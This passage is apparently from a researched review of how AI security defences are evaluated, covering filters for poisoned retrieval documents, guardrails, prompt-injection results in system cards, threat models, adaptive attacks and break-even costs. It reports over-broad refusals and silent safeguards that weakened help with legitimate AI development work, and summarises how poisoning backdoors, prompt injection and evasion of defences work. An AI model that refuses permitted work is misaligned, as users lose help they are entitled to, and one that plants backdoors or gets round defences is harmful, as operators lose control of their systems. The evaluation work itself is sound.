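The final system, which uses the probe, refuses more queries than the two systems in the middle of the table, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The probe's saving in computing is much clearer than its advantage in security, which is uncertain because the 0.0051 figure represents a single vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts.

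### Filters for poisoned documents

Many language-model systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which searches a collection for documents related to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. An attacker who can add documents to the collection may be able to change the answers, so some defences score each retrieved document and remove suspicious ones. A false positive removes a genuine document, and the user may receive a worse answer without knowing that a document is missing.

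Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested ten such defences on four collections and found that some did well because of how researchers had made the poisoned documents. Many test documents had a giveaway in their wording or length that a real attacker would not need to include. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the giveaway wording from an existing set, 93% of the documents still came up for the questions they targeted. But a filter called RAGuard now missed 76.3% of the poisoned documents, up from 19.1%, and its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758.

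In that case, AUROC gave some warning of the problem, but it gave much less for a filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves. On a medical collection, this filter originally missed none of the poisoned documents. Once length no longer distinguished them from clean documents, it missed 98.6%, although its AUROC was still 0.953. Most of the poisoned documents still scored higher than most clean ones, but nearly all now scored below the threshold.

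Moving the threshold so that the filter flagged 5% of clean documents reduced the share of poisoned documents it missed to 32.1%. An operator can set such a threshold using only clean documents, without examples of the new attack, but loses the genuine documents that the filter flags.

However, a defence's false positive rate in use may differ from the rate set in advance. The table compares each defence's target rate with the rate Kumar and Sahaym measured across the four collections. Times are averages per query on a desktop computer without a GPU.

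| Defence | Intended false positive rate | Measured false positive rate | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how predictable the text is to a language model) | 1% | 0.3% | 503 ms |
| RAGuard | 10% | 9.8% | 487 ms |
| DRS | 1% | 10.3% | 0.4 ms |
| RAGDefender | none stated | 5.7% | 19 ms |
| TrustRAG, first stage | none stated | 24.4% | 125 ms |
| NLI consistency (looks for contradictions between documents) | none stated | 42.0% | 7,258 ms |

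DRS was very fast but wrongly removed about ten times as many documents as intended. The contradiction check removed 42% of genuine documents and added more than seven seconds to each query. A GPU would shorten the longer processing times considerably but would not change which documents the defences remove.

Kumar and Sahaym also examined 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning. At least eight used poisoned documents with the giveaway wording, and another five used documents with unusual length or repetition. Twelve gave no false positive rate for the threshold they used. Only one reported a ranking measure such as AUROC, so a missing false positive rate is a much more common problem in these papers than a misleading AUROC.

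They checked their two proposed measures for spotting an easy test set on only four collections, and the measures were wrong in 40 of 90 individual comparisons. Their own filter let through 97.7% of poisoned documents from an attacker who knew about it, so they do not recommend it as a defence.

### Refusals by the filter and refusals by the model

A guardrail is a filter that checks requests before they reach a model. Most chat models have also learned to refuse harmful requests, so a test of the combined system can credit the guardrail with the model's refusals. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) separated guardrail blocks from model refusals. When a guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never responds. They counted each exact match to that message as a block and used another language model to identify refusals among the remaining replies.

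They tested a text guardrail called WildGuard with two openly available models, using 100 harmful prompts in each condition. The table shows how the results changed depending on which part of the request the guardrail could read.

| What the guardrail could read | Blocked by the guardrail | Refused by the model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the harmful content, which was outside the text | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
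| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

Only the first two conditions can occur in real use, because an attacker would not supply the original request along with the disguised one. The third can arise in testing when the software passes the original request from the benchmark to the guardrail. Attack success was 1% in that condition, compared with 25% to 48% when the guardrail read what the attacker had sent. Correcting the same mistake in tests of another defence, ECSO, reduced its largest measured benefit from 63 percentage points to 3, which was no longer statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found the same design weakness in the original test software and four other published toolkits.

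The share of refusals that come from a guardrail does not measure how much harm it prevents, since the model might have refused the same requests anyway. Measuring the harm prevented requires also testing the model without the guardrail. One model that rarely refused on its own answered harmfully in 60% of cases when the harmful content was outside the text. Two text guardrails left this rate at 59% and 61%, while a guardrail that could read the content reduced it to 2%. The text guardrails did not help in this test, but an operator would still have to run them and accept their false positives on other requests.

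Those false positives can be substantial. On plainly worded text, WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful requests and another guardrail, Llama Guard, blocked 81. Zhang and colleagues report how far these figures exceed the share of harmless requests blocked, so subtraction gives the false positive rates. WildGuard blocked about 78% of harmless requests chosen because they are hard to distinguish from harmful ones, and about 13% of more ordinary ones. Llama Guard blocked about 10% and 1%, respectively. In the earlier example of a million requests, a false positive rate of 13% would block about 130,000 legitimate requests to stop at most 100 attacks.

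### Costs for agents

An agent may choose an action, carry it out and read the result many times before it finishes a task. If a filter checks every step and a single false alarm stops the task, the chance that it interrupts a legitimate task of *n* steps is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If false alarms at different steps are independent, a filter with a 1% false positive rate at each step would interrupt about 39% of 50-step tasks, and a filter with a 0.05% rate would interrupt about 2.5%. But errors on related steps are likely to cluster, which would reduce the number of tasks affected. Letting the agent skip a suspicious document and continue would also reduce interruptions.

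Delays add up in the same way. At the speeds Kumar and Sahaym measured, RAGuard would add about 24 seconds to a task with 50 document searches, and the contradiction check would add about six minutes.

Shahriar and colleagues conclude from their survey that stronger protection for agents consistently takes more time and tokens, although only about a third of the defence papers they reviewed measure either. They also found that no type of defence does well on protection, coverage, overhead and scalability at once.

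A defence can also reduce the number of tasks a system completes. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, measured this for an assistant that answers questions about UK building regulations. The assistant uses RAG and does not take actions like a full agent, but agents that consult documents can have the same problem. He wrote 150 questions with answers that could be checked against the regulations, then tested three defences in every combination:

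- A provenance filter, which accepts text only from documents on an approved list.
- A check of the facts stored in the assistant's knowledge graph, a network of linked facts taken from the documents.
- A check of whether the cited evidence supports the finished answer.

Without a defence, the main poisoning attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions. Six of the seven combinations of defences reduced attack success enough to meet a target that He had set in advance. Every combination with the answer check did so by refusing 69% to 80% of questions under attack. On an unpoisoned collection, refusals helped reduce accuracy by up to 74 percentage points. In the main experiment, the answer check refused because it could not confirm the answer, and it never identified a contradiction between an answer and its evidence.

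The provenance filter caused no measurable loss of accuracy, but it passed the test for this by only 0.36 points, and a variant with a different method for the knowledge graph lost 32 points. The filter may have preserved accuracy partly because it let some unapproved text through. One of He's tests left a genuine amendment to the regulations off the approved list, and accuracy again showed no measurable loss, because the amendment's wording still reached the model through the knowledge graph. Poisoned text could reach the model in the same way.

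These results come from very different workloads. The 23.7% overhead is for chatbot conversations with long inputs, the delays are for searches on a desktop computer, and the accuracy losses in He's study are for questions that ask for exact figures from regulations. They show what kinds of drawbacks to expect, but they can't be used to rank the defences. Ranking them would require running each defence with the same agent on the same tasks and recording completed tasks, tokens and time.

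### What developers disclose about current models

Developers usually publish a system card with each model they release, describing its abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's cards regularly cover prompt injection. In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on an external prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Its July card for Opus 5 includes prompt injection among the tests of agents. The November card for its latest models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on prompt injection. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

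Statements like these compare models only on their resistance to attack. A model might resist more attacks because it has become better at recognising planted instructions, or because it has become more reluctant to act on anything in an email or web page. To tell which, readers need to know what share of legitimate tasks the model completed in the same test and how long those tasks took.

Information about wrongly refused requests often comes from separate tests. In its September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. This is useful to someone who wants to discuss those topics with a chatbot, but it does not show how often an agent mistakes a genuine instruction in a colleague's email for a prompt injection and ignores it.

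A count of refusals might also miss users who get a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, an older model.

Other restrictions were harder to notice. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Willison (2026) pointed out a passage in the Fable 5 card about safeguards that made the model less effective at helping people develop advanced language models. As the title suggests, users could not tell when this happened, so they could not count how often it affected legitimate work. Anthropic later made these safeguards visible.

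Anthropic is well placed to measure directly how its filters affect ordinary users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. Running both on the same legitimate tasks would show how much the extra safeguards reduce task completion and how much time they add.

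## Why do differing threat models make results hard to compare?

Robust accuracy and attack success rate measure how a particular defence performs against a particular attacker. If one paper gives the attacker a full copy of the model and another allows only a few hundred queries, the paper with the better score may have the weaker defence. Scores also depend on what the defender is given, since a repair usually does better with thousands of clean images than with a few hundred.

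### The parts of a threat model

| Part | What it settles | Assumptions that vary between studies |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | What counts as success | Any wrong answer, or one chosen wrong answer |
| Attacker's knowledge | What the attacker knows about the system | Everything, the architecture only, or nothing |
| Attacker's access | What the attacker can change or observe | Training data or inputs; full probabilities or only the final answer |
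| Attacker's budget | How much the attacker can do | Number of queries, share of data poisoned, size of the change, time |
| Chance to respond | Whether the attacker can design the attack around the defence | A fixed standard attack, or one built for this defence |
| Defender's data | What the defender knows to be clean | Nothing, a small sample, or a whole training set |
| Defender's control | What the defender can change | Training, the finished model, or only its inputs and outputs |

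Papers on attacks and papers on defences tend to set different goals for the attacker. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that attack papers usually aim for a specific wrong answer, because an attack that can produce one can also meet the easier goal of causing any error. Defence papers usually let the attacker cause any error, because a model that withstands this also withstands attempts to produce a specific one. Each choice is a strict test of the paper's own claim, but an attack paper's success rate and a defence paper's robust accuracy may rest on different definitions of a successful attack.

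Papers also use the labels "white-box", "gray-box" and "black-box" inconsistently to describe what an attacker knows. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. In one paper, a "white-box" attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the training data. In another, the white-box attacker lacks the training data, and a third paper calls nearly the same attacker "gray-box". One "black-box" attacker knows nothing about the model and has no similar data, while another starts with ready-made models for the same task. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping these labels and stating how much the attacker knows about each component of the system.

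Results also depend on how many queries the attacker is assumed to make. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) examines a defence that alters a language model's answers so that a competitor cannot easily train a cheaper model on them. The defence's inventors assumed the competitor would send each of 5,231 questions once, and the defence appeared to reduce the copy's accuracy by about 40%. When Libon and colleagues cleaned up the collected answers and allowed an average of at least two queries per question, the copy recovered almost all of its accuracy at the three weakest of the five settings they tested.

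They also derive a minimum budget for the attacker from the defence's drawbacks. The altered answers are wrong more often, so honest users have to repeat some questions. An evaluation should therefore allow the attacker at least as many attempts as an honest user needs.

### How one change reverses a ranking

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, shows how much a result can depend on one row of the table. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a string of ones and zeros, like the rising column in a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brightness of 0.67 produces the same code, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker whether to make the pixel brighter or darker.

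The inventors combined this encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to about 8 on the 255-point scale. Adversarial training alone gets about 50%, so the encoding seemed to add about 30 percentage points.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reproduced the 80% robust accuracy and then tried another attack. This attack ran the model with the real encoding, but replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. Robust accuracy fell to 30%, about 20 points below adversarial training alone. Both tests gave the attacker the same goal, the same limit on pixel changes and full knowledge of the model. The defence's inventors had also designed their attack for the encoding, so the difference lies in how well the attacker adapted to the defence.

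A warning sign in the original results was that adversarial examples made on a different model, without any use of the defended one, had reduced accuracy to 67%. An attacker with full access can also use these examples, so the best full-access attack must reduce accuracy at least as much. If a paper's full-access attack reduces accuracy by less, the attack is poor.

The combination was worse than adversarial training alone because the model was trained against the weak attack and learned to resist little else. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in many later defences that were combined with adversarial training.

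### The adaptive-attack requirement

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that every proposal for a defence should include an attempt at an adaptive attack. The attack must come after the defence is complete, and only the threat model may limit it. If the inventors then change the defence, they must attack the new version too. The paper's own attacks got past seven of the nine defences it examined, though one only partly, with the attack succeeding 45% of the time. The attacks did not bring the other two, both based on adversarial training, below their claimed robustness.

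Researchers adopted the rule quickly. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. Yet almost all of the thirteen defences they broke had already been tested this way.

Breaking these defences took no new techniques. Many inventors had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. Others had built complicated attacks that optimised the wrong objective, so even the best possible solution might not have fooled the model. The successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers.

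Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. However, they chose the defences before knowing which would fail, and they report all the results. An audit that records only whether a paper tested an adaptive attack, like the backdoor audit that produced the 58% figure, therefore gives little information about how good those tests were.

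Libon and colleagues report that language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection also failed against stronger adaptive attacks in 2025, after holding against fixed ones.

### What outsiders can reach in practice

Strong attackers make for demanding tests, but such attackers may not exist in practice. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions behind six kinds of attack: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, copying a model through queries, and two ways of extracting information about the training data. The table shows how many respondents said each part of their system was closed, and how many said outsiders could reach it. The rest gave another answer or none.

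| Part of the system | Closed | Open to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 71.6% | 6.6% |
| The model itself | 75.5% | 7.7% |
| Sending queries | 48.1% | 39.5% |
| Seeing outputs | 37% | 49.1% |

An attack usually needs several kinds of access at once. White-box evasion requires both the model and the ability to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. The figure rises to 34.6% for evasion that doesn't require the model. For a backdoor, the attacker has to alter the training data and later submit an input with the trigger, and 4.7% of respondents allowed both.

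Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six attacks are possible in practice, but that researchers often assume an unrealistically capable attacker. Their evidence for this second conclusion is strong in the case of white-box evasion, which involves direct access to the model, though an attacker may be able to approximate a model without that access.

The evidence on queries is weaker. The attacks in eight of the eleven black-box evasion papers they considered needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range, but systems that permit more queries are also open to these attacks. The higher categories add up to at least 24% of respondents whose systems would allow 1,000 queries, including nearly 16% with no limit. About 44% allowed at least some queries, so an attack that needed very few would reach many more systems.

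The low figure for training data also leaves out two indirect routes. Among respondents whose final training set was closed, at least 42% took some of the data from public sources, where an outsider might have altered it first. And 48.1% of all respondents fine-tuned models from third parties, which could already contain a backdoor. But if 30% of the training data comes from the public web, one attacker does not necessarily control all of that 30%.

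The respondents, mostly from Europe and North America, answered in 2023, and 70 of them left part of the questionnaire blank. They could describe only the access they knew about. The comparison also uses attack papers, so it does not directly measure how realistic the threat models in defence papers are.

### Simple attacks and the attacker's costs

Apruzzese and colleagues studied the same question using a security company's phishing detector, which had marked 9,174 web pages as uncertain in July 2022. They reviewed about half of these pages to find 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the image classifiers. The common tricks were changing how the imitated company's name looked, blurring its logo and cropping the picture. None of these tricks requires a gradient, although the researchers acknowledge that nobody can prove how an attacker made a given page.

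Facebook's defences against spam show why tests on a single model can mislead. The company looks first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and finally classifies the content. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer blocked them. An attack that sends thousands of queries in a short time would probably fail at the first layer, even if it worked well against the content classifier in a laboratory. Only about 20% of the 88 papers in the review report experiments on a real system, and a similar share report building more than the model itself.

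Researchers often measure an attacker's costs by counting queries. In a 2021 contest to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors, four teams achieved perfect scores:

| Final place | Queries | What is known about the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Finished on day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human work |

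The winners were the most efficient in their use of queries. The third team was probably more efficient than the winners in its use of labour, and the fourth team's method may have needed the least labour. The labour figures are rough because nobody recorded how many of the 42 days the winners worked. The winners also knew the leading scores and were trying to beat them. A defence that limits queries would stop the fourth team first, whereas one that makes each disguise harder to design would mainly hinder the other three.

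Apruzzese and colleagues want threat models to include the costs of both sides, because an attacker who expects to spend more than the attack will earn has no reason to begin, and a defender has no reason to spend more on protection than the expected damage. In their review, 57% of papers measured some kind of cost and 27% did not mention cost. The 57% includes any measurement for either side, such as queries sent or accuracy lost, so it is not comparable with the much lower percentages for reporting running time in audits of defence papers.

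*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* seems to take the opposite view, arguing that limiting the attacker's computing power is not meaningful and that a defence is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to generate instead of one. The two positions are compatible when the difference is that small, since nine more seconds of computing will deter nobody. Weeks of expert work might deter someone who sends spam for a living. But perhaps only the first attacker has to do that work, because others can reuse a published attack with almost no effort.

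### How much poisoned data to assume

In poisoning research, the attacker's main budget is the share of the training data they control. Grosse and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered 10% to 30% of the data, and the other three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10% to 30% and 12 altered less. There appears to be no similar count for defence papers, but Abad and colleagues poisoned 0.5% to 20% of the data when comparing 15 backdoor defences.

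A percentage may be the wrong unit for measuring how much of a language model's training data is poisoned. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger ones. They planted a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it did not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

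Earlier work assumed a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length Souly and colleagues used. The assumption overstates the number of documents this attacker needed by a factor of about 600.

The assumed share also changes how wasteful a defence appears. Suppose a filter catches every poisoned document but wrongly removes 1% of clean ones. If all documents have the same average length, the largest model's training set would hold about 155 million documents.

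| Poisoned share | Poisoned documents removed | Clean documents removed | Share of removals that are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.5 million | 1.4 million | about 92% |
| 0.00016% | 250 | 1.5 million | about 0.016% |

As with the chatbot filters, a larger share of the removals are mistakes when attacks are rarer. In the second row, the filter discards about 6,200 clean documents for each poisoned one. Real filters may also catch a smaller proportion of the poison when it is rare, because some look for clusters of similar examples and have fewer poisoned examples to group.

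The figure of 250 applies to a simple backdoor in models much smaller than today's largest. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a finished model, they found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In *TARE*'s tests on image classifiers, ten poisoned pictures were sometimes enough. That is 0.02% of CIFAR-10's training set, far below the shares in most of the surveyed papers.

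### Averages that hide the easiest targets

Some poisoning attacks aim to change a model's prediction for a single input without affecting its other predictions. Researchers usually pick targets at random and report the average success rate. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used one such attack to try to make a model misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures of planes as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1% of the data and repeated every attack eight times. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 attacks succeeded every time and 17.44% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

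Two defences could produce almost the same average attack success rate here but protect very different people. If one blocked every attack except those that always succeeded, the average would fall to 58.67%. If another cut each attack's success rate by a quarter, the average would fall to 59.2%. The first would not help the owners of the most vulnerable pictures, whereas with the second no attack would succeed every time.

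The worst case also depends on whether the claim is about an attack or a defence. Showing that an attack is powerful requires testing it on the targets that are hardest to poison, while a defence should be tested on the easiest. The researchers found that pictures whose predicted label wavers during ordinary training are easier to poison, so a defender can look for vulnerable ones without running an attack. Their main measure for CIFAR-10 required training the model from 100 different starting points. It also needs a clean training set, which a defender who suspects poisoning may not have.

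### Federated learning

In federated learning, many participants, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client computes an update on its own data, and a central server combines the updates. A malicious client can poison its data or tamper directly with its update.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) audited 50 papers on defences for federated learning. About 30% tested only on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that is naturally hard to poison, and 40% used only simple attacks. A common assumption is that 20% of clients are malicious. That means two corrupt hospitals in a group of ten, but in a network of a million phones the attacker would have to control 200,000.

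Defences also differ in whether they assume that the server has a small dataset of its own for checking updates. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that researchers often test defences against tampered updates separately from defences against poisoned data, so an operator who faces both threats has no common result for comparing the defences.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) argues that researchers should not claim a defence is robust in practice if they have tested it only against artificially strengthened attacks. One possible reason is that strong attacks can be easy to notice. A defence that learns to reject large, frequent malicious updates may miss an attacker who takes part only occasionally and changes little.

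### Worst-case or realistic attackers?

The case for worst-case testing rests partly on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography. It led Carlini and colleagues to let a defence keep something secret only if it can be replaced. Employees, suppliers and anyone who obtains a copy of the software may learn how a defence works, and attackers can infer more from its behaviour. An operator can replace a leaked key in minutes but may have to train a new model if the design leaks.

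Worst-case tests also provide a common reference point. If everything a weaker attacker can do is also open to a stronger one, then:

robust accuracy under the best strong attack ≤ robust accuracy under the best weak attack

A good result against the strong attacker therefore carries over to the weak one, but a ranking of defences may not. In an invented example, defence A has 60% robust accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge and 65% against one who can only send queries, while defence B has 45% and 80%. A is better in the worst case, but B is better for an operator whose attackers can only send queries. If that operator tested only the worst case, they would wrongly choose A.

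Apruzzese and colleagues also think it unfair for peer reviewers to reject a paper merely because the attacker it considers lacks perfect knowledge, if such an attacker is likely. One of their own reviewers replied that it is reasonable to claim a defence holds against attackers who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on attackers not knowing what the defence does. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted this and agreed that a defence that withstands attackers with perfect knowledge would be better still.

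One can apply the distinction by asking whether the defence would still work if its inventors published a full description. A cap on queries would, because attackers who know about the cap are still subject to it, though they might open more accounts. Thermometer encoding did not work once it had been fully described. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* makes a similar distinction. It allows the defender to keep some things secret, such as the model's weights, but says a convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can send queries.

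Limits on access can also disappear. Grosse and colleagues warn against basing a security assessment on settings that someone can easily change. For example, Libon and colleagues note that some commercial language model providers let users supply the first words of the model's answer, while others have withdrawn the option. In their tests, this feature alone made the defence against copying nearly useless at higher query budgets. A result that depends on such a limit holds only while the limit is in place, so the operator needs to repeat the test when the limit changes.

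## When is a defence worth its cost?

A defence is worth using if the attacks it stops would have cost the operator more than the extra mistakes, training and computing it brings. For an average robust image classifier, this is true when at least about 12% of inputs are attacks, if a mistake caused by an attack does as much harm as an ordinary mistake. If it does a hundred times as much harm, the threshold is about 0.14%.

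### The break-even model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the expected cost of mistakes with and without a robust model. Their comparison uses five quantities:

- *A*, the clean accuracy of the undefended model
- *z*, the clean accuracy lost by making the model robust
- *p*, the share of inputs that are attacks
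- *c*ₙ, the cost of an ordinary mistake
- *c*ₐ, the cost of a mistake on an attacked input

They assume that every attack on the undefended model succeeds. The robust model defeats every attack, but it still gets attacked inputs wrong as often as ordinary ones. The two models cost the same when:

*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p* = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*)

The undefended model is on the left and the robust one on the right. Cancelling what both sides share leaves:

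*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*

The left side is now the damage the robust model prevents, and the right side is the cost of its extra ordinary mistakes. (The simplified equation printed in the paper leaves out a *z*.) If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the equation reduces to *z* = *pA*.

Raff and colleagues give the example of a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs. A defence can be worth using only if it lowers accuracy by no more than 0.95 points (1% of 95%), so a robust replacement must be at least 94.05% accurate. Robust models rarely come that close. The average loss on the main CIFAR-10 test is about 7.6 points, which would be justified only if attacks made up at least about 8% of inputs.

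### Adding training and running costs

Let *D* be the extra cost of the robust model per prediction. At break-even, the damage prevented has to cover *D* as well as the additional mistakes:

*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) − *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z* = *D*

If both kinds of mistake cost the same amount *c*, this becomes *c* = *D*/(*pA* − *z*). Raff and colleagues state the same result, but it does not follow from their printed equation, which has a minus sign where there should be a plus.

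For training, *D* is the extra training cost divided by the number of predictions the model makes before its owner replaces it. In an invented example, robust training costs an extra $80,000, each mistake costs $1, the undefended model is 95% accurate, 5% of inputs are attacks and the robust model loses two points of accuracy. The robust model then saves $0.0475 − $0.02 = $0.0275 per prediction and recovers the $80,000 after about 2.9 million predictions. A company that retrains every quarter needs that many predictions each quarter to break even. If the accuracy loss were 4.75 points or more, the robust model would never recover its training cost.

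Raff and colleagues estimate that robust training takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. This is much higher than the roughly nine times that Bartoldson and colleagues counted for a standard training step. The higher figure may be fair for a company that also needs a larger network and far more training images, but it overstates the computing needed to add adversarial training to an existing recipe.

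Some defences cost little to set up but a lot to run. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), a study of the side effects of jailbreak defences, found that those that use several rounds of model calls can become prohibitively expensive. Simple rule-based methods preserved the models' reasoning ability far better than methods that ask the model to reflect on its answer. A more elaborate defence can therefore raise both *D* and *z*.

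### When the defence sometimes fails

No robust model stops every attack. Let *R* be its robust accuracy, and continue to assume that the undefended model fails on every attacked input. Leaving training and running costs aside, the defence prevents damage of *c*ₐ*pR* and adds ordinary mistakes costing *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*. The break-even attack rate is therefore given by:

*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*c*ₙ/*c*ₐ) × *z*/*R*

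The table applies this formula to accuracy figures from *VanillaBench*. The resulting attack rates do not appear in that paper or in Raff and colleagues' work. The first four rows compare the average robust model on each test with an undefended network of similar design. The last row compares the most robust CIFAR-10 model, which is 93.6% accurate on clean images, with an undefended accuracy of 96%, which is typical of its family of networks.

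| Robust model | *z* (points) | *R* | Break-even attack rate, equal costs | Attack mistakes cost 10 times as much | Attack mistakes cost 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change 8/255 | 7.59 | 53.44% | 12.4% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, combined change 0.5 | 3.50 | 76.36% | 4.4% | 0.46% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100, largest change 8/255 | 17.47 | 32.12% | 35.2% | 5.2% | 0.54% |
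| ImageNet, largest change 4/255 | 8.52 | 46.69% | 15.4% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 model, 8/255 | 2.4 | 75.28% | 3.1% | 0.32% | 0.03% |

The break-even rate for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is about a quarter of the rate for an average one. But it rises from 3.1% to 7.3% when the baseline is the best undefended model of any design, which is 99.5% accurate.

A stronger attack would make the defence less worthwhile. If an attack halved the average CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy, the break-even rate at equal costs would rise from 12.4% to about 22%. A weaker attacker can also raise the rate, because the undefended model then classifies some attacked inputs correctly. In that case, *R* in the formula should be the difference between the two models' accuracies under attack. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time,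 so an undefended model facing them would still classify at least 67% of attacked inputs correctly. Even if the average robust model were as accurate under attack as on clean images (87.5%), it would add at most 20.5 points, and the break-even rate would be at least 27%.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) had earlier derived the same rule for equal costs, using the difference in accuracy under attack, in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*. From published results for two kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they calculated that defending was not worthwhile at attack rates below about 17% for the first kind and 10% for the second. For the second kind, the setting its inventors preferred was best only above about 30%, and a different setting did better between 10% and 30%.

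### Which numbers are missing

Most of the omissions found in audits of defence papers leave one term of the formula blank or make it unreliable.

| Term | What papers leave out | How often, where someone has counted |
|---|---|---|
| *z*, for a changed model | Clean accuracy, or the undefended model's clean accuracy | About 54% of backdoor papers give no clean accuracy, though some describe detectors that do not affect it |
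| *z*, for a filter | The false positive rate at the threshold used | 12 of 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned documents |
| *R* | A test against an adaptive attacker, without which *R* may be far too high | About 42% of backdoor papers |
| *D* | Running time or other computing cost | About 95% of backdoor papers give no execution time; 64% of agent-defence papers measure no computing cost |

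No paper can supply *p*, *c*ₙ or *c*ₐ, because they depend on the operator's business. Raff and colleagues use loans to show how much the two costs can differ. An ordinary borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, or a court may order them to, but a fraudster may already have moved it abroad.

An operator can estimate the attack rate, *p*, by carefully checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If a sample of *n* inputs contains no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. About 210 inputs are enough to rule out a rate of 1.4%, and about 2,100 to rule out 0.14%. This works only if the checkers can recognise an attack, and attackers often design their inputs to look ordinary. A clean sample is also only weak evidence about the attack rate in later months.

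### Attackers respond to the defence

The formula treats the attack rate as fixed, but attackers decide whether to attack partly by looking at their chances. In Samsinger and colleagues' model, an attacker who has already paid any start-up costs profits from attacking when:

attack success rate > (cost per attempt + penalty for failure) / (reward for success + penalty for failure)

Suppose each attempt costs the attacker one cent, a success earns $1 and a failure carries no penalty. Attacking is then profitable if more than 1% of attempts succeed. About 47% succeed against the average robust CIFAR-10 model, so it would not deter anyone. If each failure cost the attacker another $2, perhaps through a closed account, attacking would be profitable only if more than 67% of attempts succeeded. The same model would then deter these attackers entirely, a larger benefit than the break-even formula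 gives it.

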